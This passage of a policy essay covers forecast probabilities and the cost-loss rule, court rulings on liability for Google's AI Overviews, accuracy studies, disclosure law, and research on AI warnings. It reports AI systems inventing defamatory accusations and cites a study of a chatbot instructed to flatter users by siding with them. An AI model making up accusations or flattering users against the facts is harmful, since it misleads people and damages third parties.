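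Players who saw only the forecast temperature made decisions that cost an average of $330 more than the best possible ones. The excess was $223 for players who also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and $205 for those who saw it as a number of days out of 100. Both of these groups also trusted the forecasts more. A fourth group received a recommendation from a program that applied the 17% rule correctly. Its excess was $293, not significantly better than with the temperature alone. The program usually advised salting, which usually turned out to be unnecessary, and players stopped following it after an average of only three nights.

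The benefit disappeared among players who had started with a run of inaccurate forecasts. And when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, players who saw the probability salted less often than the others, though salting was the right choice. Apparently they thought a 20% chance was too small to act on. Of 155 players who saw probabilities, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

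So people need a recommendation as well as a probability. In a follow-up experiment, LeClerc found that players did best with both. In another, with a 20% threshold, he tried to win back trust by making the program recommend salt only when the probability reached 30%. This reduced false alarms from 64% to 60% of its recommendations and had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability improved both decisions and compliance.

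The players were mostly students aged about 19 with a few dollars at stake, and people facing a hurricane may behave differently. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits do not depend on higher education.

### When a forecast goes wrong

In November 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the time the agency issued a gale warning the next morning, the boats could not turn back. The storm brought winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet, and four fishermen died. A weather buoy near the fishing grounds had been sending unreliable wind data for months, and a trial court found that the government had been negligent in not repairing or replacing it.

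In *Brown v. United States*, Judge Aldrich (1986) reversed that decision for a federal appeals court. American law shields the government from claims over "discretionary" functions, even when it has used its discretion badly, and deciding how much to invest in forecasting is one of these functions. He contrasted the case with one from 1955, in which the government let a lighthouse go dark while officially listing the light as working. The government was liable in that case because it had misled sailors about a present fact, whereas the fishermen in *Brown* had relied on a prediction, which everyone knows can fail.

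The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1987. A later Department of Justice brief, *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, cites a 2001 ruling that applied the same protection when the National Weather Service failed to warn of riptides.

The court also rejected the claim that the government should have told sailors it was no longer using the buoy's wind data. Aldrich thought it was "highly reasonable" not to disclose the inner workings of forecasts. This is the least persuasive part of the decision as a guide to good practice. An agency may not have the money to repair a buoy, but a notice that the buoy's data are missing costs very little, and a captain could have used it to decide how far to trust the forecast.

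The L'Aquila trial in Italy was about reassurances given to the public before an earthquake. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, government advisers met in the town to discuss the risk of a large earthquake. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter.

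Prosecutors charged the scientists with assessing the risk carelessly and wrongly reassuring residents, some of whom stayed indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. Critics around the world nonetheless accused the court of punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

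Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of a large earthquake could have justified sleeping in the car for someone in a fragile old house. A calming message took that choice away. An AI system that wrongly tells someone they don't need to see a doctor takes away a similar choice.

### Could a chatbot do this?

Most chatbot errors are more like the dark lighthouse than the missed storm. A voter registration deadline is already set, so a chatbot that gives the wrong date has misstated a present fact. The government is also immune partly because it must divide public money among public services, and a company doesn't have that excuse. But a chatbot can be uncertain about a settled fact, and it could state that uncertainty as a probability.

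A user could then apply the cost-loss rule to decide whether to check an answer. If checking takes €1 worth of time and acting on a wrong answer would cost €50, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2%. The user therefore needs a probability of error for each answer. A service that publishes only an average error rate of 2% doesn't help, because some of its answers may be nearly certain and others little better than guesses.

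Scoring is the harder problem, because most chatbot answers are never checked, whereas everyone knows by the next day whether it rained. A provider could still grade a sample. Grading 1,000 randomly chosen answers that its system had marked "90% sure" would show the true accuracy of such answers to within about two percentage points. The provider could publish the results in a table like Brier's, with separate rows for medicine, law and tax, since a system may be well calibrated on one subject and overconfident on another.

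A forecast of rain concerns one event, but a chatbot's answer may contain many claims. Users therefore need to be told whether a stated confidence covers a single claim or the whole answer.

It is less clear whether language models can supply reliable probabilities. OpenAI's Adam Kalai and colleagues, who proved that base models must make errors, explain calibration with the same example of rainy days. But their proof requires a match only at a single cut-off, while a forecaster's percentages should match at every level. A base model also assigns probabilities to exact wordings, and a true answer can be worded in thousands of ways, so the probability of one sentence is not the model's confidence in the fact.

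Confidence targets don't require the model to state a percentage. An auditor can set a target of 90% and check that more than 90% of the model's answers are correct. If providers let users choose the target, a patient could choose 90% and a film fan 50%, which would set each threshold according to the cost-loss rule.

Developers can also train a model to state a percentage. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed giving a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but someone would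 still have to check the percentages on the questions people really ask.

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect hallucinations this way. The method may be becoming less useful as models improve. In the 2026 test on questions that people find easy, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions that it got wrong every time, so repeated questioning would have made the model look certain of false answers.

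## Why search engines were excused and AI answers may not be

Long before chatbots existed, a search for a disease or a company could turn up pages that were badly wrong. Search engine operators know they still list many such pages, but the law rarely holds them responsible until someone complains. Providers of AI answers would benefit from the same leniency. Google has perhaps the best claim to it, because its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, link to web pages as their sources. In 2026, a Munich court rejected that claim, while a Berlin court largely accepted it.

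### The excuse for listing false pages

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine operator to make sure that a page is lawful before listing it, as summarised by the Munich regional court in LG München I (2026). The Federal Court reasoned that the operator did not write the pages it lists and cannot check them all. The operator usually has no contact with the author, so it cannot find out whether an accusation is true. The court also reasoned that people could not navigate the mass of data online without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten a business that the law accepts and society wants.

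Search engines didn't write the pages they link to, but that alone would be a weak excuse. A newspaper doesn't write its readers' letters either, but it can be liable for printing a defamatory one, partly because an editor can read the letters first.

A search engine operator also loses this excuse, and has to act, once a specific complaint makes it aware of a violation that is obvious at first glance. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this rule "notice and take-down". A dentist could probably get a defamatory page removed from the results by sending the operator a court judgment against it, but probably not by merely insisting that a patient's complaint is untrue, because the operator can't tell which of them is right.

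In 2013 the Federal Court had been stricter about autocomplete, the function that suggests how to finish a query. When a search engine suggests adding "fraud" to someone's name, the operator's own program has produced that combination from other users' queries. The court held the operator responsible for its suggestions in principle, but did not require it to check them in advance, and the duty to act usually began with a complaint. An operator can therefore be the source of a statement without having to verify it beforehand.

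American law protects operators more. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied this even when the service knew about a defamatory statement and left it up, so the victim generally has to sue the author. But the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, so whether it protects a service from liability for an AI summary depends on who created the summary. The two German courts disagreed about much the same point.

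### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The LG München I judgment reproduces two versions of the overview. According to the first, the shop was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions, often changed its name and ignored letters. The overview advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful. Six days later, a second version added that the shop sent unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people couldn't remember.

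The system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business, and that warning did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary, which the first overview had also named. No linked page connected either company with the firms behind the alleged scam.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

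The court still issued an interim injunction on 28 May. Google had not given a binding promise to stop, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. Each violation can cost it up to €250,000. Since Google generates new text for every search, deleting one bad answer does not prevent another. The surest way to comply would be to show no overview for searches on these names.

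The judges forbade eight of the ten statements the main publisher objected to. They did not forbid the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because this isn't damaging in itself and the publisher had not disproved it. They also rejected a complaint about the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means, saying that neither overview contained it. But the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with nearly those words.

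### Google's own statement

Under German law, an operator that helps people find other people's content is liable only indirectly, usually after a complaint, but one that makes the content its own is directly liable, like an author. LG München I treated the overview as Google's own content for two reasons. The overview answered the query with its own wording and structure, including a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. More importantly, it contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

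The publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless, because they were asking for an injunction. (Fault did matter in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American case, and in one in Hangzhou, China.)

The judges then considered whether the Federal Court's reasons for excusing search engines also applied to AI Overviews, starting with the difficulty of checking. Google cannot easily find out whether a stranger's accusation is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it used. That comparison would have been enough in this case, because none of the pages made the connection.

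The judges also said that people don't need overviews to use the web, since the list of links already makes the volume of data manageable. A service can deserve legal protection without being indispensable, but the Federal Court had made an exception for search engines because people cannot do without them, and that reason doesn't extend to an optional summary.

The comparison with autocomplete didn't help Google either. Autocomplete suggests a question, while the overview supplied an answer.

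Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have looked it up. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside is correct, because many people read only the front page. The overview likewise made sense by itself, and it carried no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its use if everyone had to check every link.

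This is the most persuasive part of the judgment. Google offers the overview to save people from reading the pages, so it can hardly rely on them to read them. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people are less likely to click on links when a summary appears.

At the hearing, Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. The judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could make the comparison without contacting anyone. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this refusal may matter more to operators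 than the question of authorship. An operator that has to investigate every plausible complaint needs far more staff, or better software, than one that only removes obvious violations.

Finally, the court considered who else the publishers could have sued. They had no claim against the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never accused the publishers of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a victim whose case required a closer look would have no remedy against anyone.

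That argument works best for invented accusations, but the judgment also covers claims based on real customer reviews. Google pointed to reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and unhelpful service. The court held that Google had made such complaints its own by rewording them as facts. It also treated them as untrue, because Google had to prove damaging factual claims and anonymous reviews were not enough to do so. An overview that said "some reviewers complain that their subscriptions never arrived" would at least have been accurate, whether or not the reviewers were right.

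The burden of proof has a downside for consumers, because a company that cheats its customers could get an accurate warning removed if Google had no stronger evidence than reviews.

### The perfume case in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application against the same feature. A perfume distributor objected that when people searched for "scent twins" of its brands, the overviews listed cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. It accused Google of infringing its trade marks and competing unfairly.

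Under EU law, a company uses a trade mark only if it controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges thought a reasonably attentive user would recognise the overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. They also held that Google had no decisive influence on the text, which depended on what others had published. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor are not competitors, and because Google earned nothing from the links in the overviews.

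SKW Schwarz points out that the Berlin overviews largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich ones went beyond them. The two decisions would then be compatible, because an operator would be responsible only for what it adds. But the Berlin judges did not compare the text with its sources claim by claim, and their reasoning could also apply to an overview that misstated its sources.

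The kind of law involved offers a simpler way to reconcile the decisions. If a magazine prints an article about cheap alternatives to famous perfumes, the article is its own statement and it is responsible for any falsehoods, but it isn't selling perfume under someone else's brand. The Berlin court could have dismissed the trade mark claim on this ground without deciding whose statement the overview was.

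The finding that Google has no decisive influence is hard to accept. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers look. The Munich overviews also show that the text does not depend only on what others have published.

The firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, so it is not obvious that putting the result into sentences should make the operator an author. This argument is less convincing when the sentences contain an accusation that nobody else has made. Grünecker also fears that operators would respond to liability by suppressing too much, which is a serious concern, especially given who bears the burden of proof in Munich.

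Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich decision, which was not yet final (Connor 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It told the technology site The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way overviews work in general. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin decision (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*).

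The Federal Court may address the issue through another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists three other German rulings consistent with the Munich decision. A Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and a court in Hamm relied on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. Vetrugno calls this convergence, but the Berlin decision doesn't fit the pattern.

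### "The overwhelming majority of responses"

Google's public defence, quoted by Techdirt, is that it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". Overall accuracy is relevant to whether Google should offer overviews at all, but the Munich court prohibited only particular statements about two companies. The accuracy of other responses doesn't excuse those statements, just as a newspaper that libels someone can't defend itself by pointing out that the rest of the edition was correct.

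Techdirt worries that Google might have to withdraw AI overviews from Germany if higher courts agree with the Munich court, because no AI system can be right every time. Chatbot providers would be worse off, because a chatbot has nothing to offer without AI answers. Much depends on whether providers must prevent every false statement in advance or only correct them after a complaint, which the Munich judges left open. A provider with a 2% error rate can stay in business under the correction rule, but probably not if it must prevent every error.

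Google's claim about accuracy is also hard to test. The best evidence is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending American searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

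| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS, a ticket site |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages described a flyby) |
| Pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 |

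The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported, and most of these are omissions. The credibility of the sources made little difference to whether an overview represented them correctly, so Google could not solve the problem just by citing more credible pages.

Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims cluster in some overviews, since a random spread would put that figure at about 78%. If a response is "accurate" only when the cited pages support every claim, 42% of overviews qualify, which is not an overwhelming majority. If it is accurate whenever no cited page contradicts any claim, at least 65% qualify, and possibly many more, since one overview can contain several contradicted claims.

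The checking was fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, and their final judgement matched 98. In the other two cases, the model had rated the overview's claims as better supported than they were. But the model could not read social media posts or videos, which some overviews cite. If those sources supported every claim that might have come from them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The searches were also unusual because about half were about sport.

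### Unsupported and false

A claim is unsupported if the cited pages do not back it up, and false if it does not match the facts. Claims are often one but not the other.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A correct date taken from an official page | A wrong date taken from a page that has it wrong |
| **Unsupported** | A correct temperature taken from a live weather feed | The link between the Munich publishers and the scam |

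In the category that contained most weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. Many of the unsupported claims were probably correct when users saw them. Google apparently takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers on the cited weather pages had changed by the time Xu and colleagues collected those pages.

The method also misses falsehoods that an overview copies from a bad source. The 11.0% therefore measures how often a user who followed the links would fail to find confirmation, not how often the claims are false. The true share of false claims could be higher or lower.

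The two kinds of falsehood also differ in whom the victim can pursue. When an overview repeats a false page, the victim can pursue that page's author, but when no page supports the falsehood, the operator may be the only party left to pursue, as in Munich.

The figures also depend on which pages count as support. Xu and colleagues found that support was highest for health, at 94.8%, but they had only 74 health overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 medical overviews and estimated that the cited text supported only 56.7% of the statements it could score, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. A fifth of all the statements were factual but had no citation.

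The two studies used different searches, software and tests. The medical study checked each statement against the text cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. A correct statement linked to the wrong page therefore fails the first test but passes the second if another cited page supports it. The stricter test is more relevant to a patient who clicks a link to check a dose, while the looser one is closer to a court's question of whether the operator made something up.

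Xu and colleagues' method also closely resembles the comparison the Munich judges expected of Google. The researchers used an ordinary commercial model, so Google could presumably run a similar check before showing an overview, and it would probably have caught the accusation against the publishers. But deleting every unsupported claim would remove an average of 1.4 claims from each overview, including some true ones, such as the correct temperatures.

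## What users must be told

The Munich court did not accept that people should have to check Google's summaries themselves. Chatbot providers still leave most of the checking to users, usually with a small-print warning near the chat box that AI can make mistakes.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot says yes. He shouldn't take it unless his doctor agrees, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A disclosure duty could give him five pieces of information, some much more helpful than others.

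### Five things a provider could disclose

An AI label shows users that a program wrote the answer. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT already knows this, but a patient who sends one to his clinic's message service might assume, without the label, that a nurse had looked at his records.

A user who reads a general warning learns that the chatbot's answer may be wrong. This is true of every answer it gives, so the user has no more reason to check this answer than one about cinema times. They can check everything, which would use up most of the time the chatbot saves them, or carry on as before.

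A field error rate is the share of a system's answers on one subject, such as drug interactions, that are wrong. A user who knows this rate can apply the cost-loss rule, under which checking an answer is worthwhile if the error rate is higher than the cost of checking divided by the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Suppose the rate is 3%, phoning a pharmacist takes €2 worth of the user's time, and acting on a wrong answer would cost the user €1,000 on average. Checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.2%, so the user should phone. If a mistake would cost only €5, the threshold would be 40%, and the user could skip the call.

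A confidence figure applies to an individual answer. Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions about drug interactions, gets 30 wrong and marks 100 answers as doubtful. If 25 of the errors are among the marked answers, users who check only the marked answers will catch 25 errors. If they checked 100 answers at random, they would catch about 3.

An incident record lists what has gone wrong since release. It is the only disclosure that alerts users to faults the provider discovers after they have used the system. If the provider discovered last week that an update had made the system overlook interactions with blood thinners, a patient could reconsider advice he received a month ago. Few patients would read the record, though, so the provider would have to contact those affected, as a carmaker does in a recall. Pharmacists, hospitals and journalists would probably use the record more.

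### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to carry an AI label unless it is already obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world’s first AI law*, reports that organisations must also label AI-generated text meant for the public if no human has reviewed it. Both rules are in Article 50.

The act requires more for high-risk systems. Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also list known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. Together these amount to a general warning and a field error rate, but the instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital, and its patients might never see them. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, eight months later than for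 the listed high-risk categories, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. A general chatbot that someone asks about ibuprofen is not in one of the listed categories.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office, but neither duty requires them to give users a record of incidents.

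California's Assembly Bill 3030 has applied since January 2025. A clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law would cover the warfarin answer if the man's clinic had sent it, but not if he got it from ChatGPT.

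| Disclosure | AI Act, general chatbots | AI Act, high-risk systems | California, clinics' AI messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | To users | To users | To patients, unless a professional reviewed the message |
| General warning | No | To the deployer | No |
| Field error rate | No | To the deployer | No |
| Confidence in this answer | No | No | No |
| Incident record | To authorities, for the most capable models | To authorities | No |

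The most useful part of the Californian rule may be the instructions for reaching a human, because they make it easier for a patient to check the answer without knowing any error rate. They aren't in the table because they contain no information about the system.

### The vanishing medical disclaimer

None of these laws requires a chatbot to add a medical disclaimer to its answers, and by 2025 most models had stopped adding one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023,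 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

The yearly averages depend on which models they include, and the 2022 figure comes from only one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the disclaimer rate also fell within OpenAI's series, to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health.

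The study may overstate what users lost. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model has no medical licence. They also used the programming interface for developers, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a provider's website. Their figure for medical images, 1.05% in 2025, is harder to accept because it doesn't fit their own breakdown by model, in which one of the four models from that year added disclaimers to its answers about 26% of skin photographs and 69% of chest X-rays.

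### Do warnings change what people do?

The decline in disclaimers matters only if they worked. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies and distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can make users doubt an answer more without changing whether they check it or rely on it. They conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects.

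An AI label seems to have little effect on people who already know they are using a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to side with them. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A more specific banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. But people who saw it remained about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. Flattery concerns people's view of themselves, so it may be harder to resist than a false statement about a drug. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual errors would work better.

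Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students switched diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title is a little too strong, because the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of switching. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial shows how far students deferred to ChatGPT, not whether a warning helps people catch mistakes.

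Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, separated good advice from bad. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some also saw a line beginning "Remember to verify this information".

On the logic questions, people who saw this line followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 71% against 66%. A warning should do both, since one that only makes people more suspicious would also lead them to reject right advice. On the bean jars, the warning did not reliably improve the balance between following good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this balance across three interventions, and only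 this warning's result on the logic questions was statistically significant, which could easily be luck. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so any benefit came from thinking again, not from checking.

A longer warning can reduce trust more than a short one. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards that explained particular risks and gave examples of bad health answers. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 among the 116 people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among the 384 who saw cards. Cards specifically about health risks lowered trust further. But people who saw cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 among those who saw only the disclaimer).

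Lower trust is not a benefit in itself, because if the man with the warfarin question becomes equally suspicious of right and wrong answers, he may ignore a correct warning about bleeding. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people relied less on wrong answers in particular. They did find that, compared with people who did not see the cards, those who saw them were more confident about when to rely on AI if they knew more about it, and less confident if they disliked effortful thinking.

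Evidence from politics is somewhat more encouraging. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants stated their views, saw either a general warning or nothing, and then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The warning helped. One possible reason is that people have practice at resisting persuasion and need only a reminder. If so, a warning may help less against factual errors, such as a wrong answer about ibuprofen, because they don't look like attempts to persuade.

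### When the system expresses doubt

A confidence figure would be more useful to a user than a general warning, and language models contain some of the information needed to produce one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and estimate the chance that each was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

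A useful confidence figure should be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

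In a second experiment, some explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", and readers lowered their estimates of the chance that the answer was correct. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. A provider could therefore give users some of the information in the model's probabilities by making the model's wording match them.

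Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. To benefit from knowing that an answer is doubtful, a user needs a better source, such as the pharmacist whom the man with the warfarin question can phone. The models in this study were much weaker than today's, so the size of the gap may have changed.

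How a system expresses doubt matters too. Bo and colleagues tested an interface that highlighted words in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice more often (62% instead of 44%) but followed right advice less often (52% instead of 66%), though the drop in following right advice could be due to chance.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two approaches that look more promising. In one experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources, which make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on the system's answers, right or wrong. In another experiment, a description of where the system tended to fail helped people catch more errors on three kinds of task. Such a description resembles a field error rate, but in words. None of the 18 studies tested an incident record.

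### "The user was warned"

A provider's warning shifts the risk to the user only if the user saw it, understood it, could tell from it what to do, and had a feasible way to check the system's answer.

A user may not have seen the warning. Zhou and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each card, which few commercial products would do. A permanent line under the chat box is easy to ignore after many visits, and Bo and colleagues caution that their own disclaimer might also lose its effect over time. If another company builds an app on the model, the provider's warning may not appear in it.

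If he did see the warning, he may have taken "mistakes" to mean small slips. He needed to know that the system can state a dangerous falsehood as fluently as a fact. Zhou and colleagues found that, among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more. Marketing can also undermine a warning. Blanchard and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which paid a $193,000 penalty in a US Federal Trade Commission case for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Its customers had little way to know whether to believe the advertising or the small print.

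The usual warning that a system can make mistakes is too vague to act on, because it applies equally to every answer. If the warning were instead "This system often misses interactions with blood thinners, so ask a pharmacist," a user who takes blood thinners would know that it applied to them and what to do. Only the provider is likely to have the test results and complaints needed to write such a specific warning.

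The man can check the answer if a pharmacy is open. Checking is much harder for someone with a rare disease or a question about foreign law, who may have turned to the chatbot because nobody else was available. Even a capable system doesn't guarantee that people will reach the right conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using a chatbot did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The same people probably wouldn't catch the rare answer that is wrong.

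Sometimes all four conditions are met. A hospital pharmacist who knows a tool's error rate, sees its sources and has a reference book on the desk can fairly take responsibility for checking its answers. The standard disclaimer on a public chatbot puts very few of its users in that position. (Whether a warning protects the provider in court is a separate question.)

Providers can reasonably reply that adults may choose a fallible tool, just as they may buy an old car or take a friend's advice. A man who prefers an instant answer with a 3% chance of error to waiting for the pharmacy to open may be making a sensible choice, at least if the question is about vitamins. A rule that denied him the answer would replace his judgement with a regulator's.

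A user can choose to accept a 3% error rate only if he knows about it, and nobody has to tell him. The argument that adults can accept this risk for themselves is therefore a reason to make providers disclose field error rates. It doesn't excuse errors that a provider could cheaply have prevented. Makers of medical devices have to improve the design before they rely on warnings, even though their customers are adults too.

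Warning users also doesn't protect people who never chose to use the tool. If a mother asks a chatbot how much medicine to give her child, she sees the warning, but the child bears the risk of a wrong dose. Li and colleagues describe a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. He could at least recognise it as false. If a neighbour or an employer had asked instead, they would have seen the warning, and he would have suffered the damage without knowing anyone had asked.

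## Uses that should be barred or limited

A warning does little to protect a child whose mother has asked a chatbot how much medicine to give. Legislators and companies can bar or limit such uses through domain restrictions.

A legislature could, for example, ban software that calculates insulin doses. It could instead license only the uses a company has tested, so that the company may offer the software to adults with type 2 diabetes but not to children. Or it could limit who may use the software, such as to doctors and pharmacists.

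### When to restrict a use

A restriction prevents the harm done by wrong answers and gives up the benefit of right ones. Suppose that a share *p* of answers is wrong and that users catch a share *d* of the wrong answers before acting on them. An error that someone acts on does harm *L*, and a share *r* of that harm can be put right later. A right answer brings a benefit *b*. Both *L* and *b* are measured against what the user would have done without the system. Withholding the answers then does more good than harm if

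*p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of dosing questions wrong, parents catch 10% of its errors, and each uncaught error does €10,000 of irreversible harm. The expected harm is €90 per answer. If a right answer is worth €20, the chatbot shouldn't answer parents' dosing questions. Pharmacists who caught 95% of the errors would reduce the expected harm to €5, so it would make sense to let only pharmacists use it. It would also make sense to license a tested product with an error rate of 0.1%, because its expected harm would be €9 per answer even if parents used it. A ban makes sense for uses where neither better testing nor better-qualified users would bring the expected harm below the benefit.

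Severe harm also makes a licence harder to get. In this example, parents could use the chatbot once its error rate fell to about 0.2%, which a tester could show with about 1,350 error-free answers. If an uncaught error did €1 million of harm, the tester would need about 135,000 of them, so a product might be good enough without anyone being able to show it.

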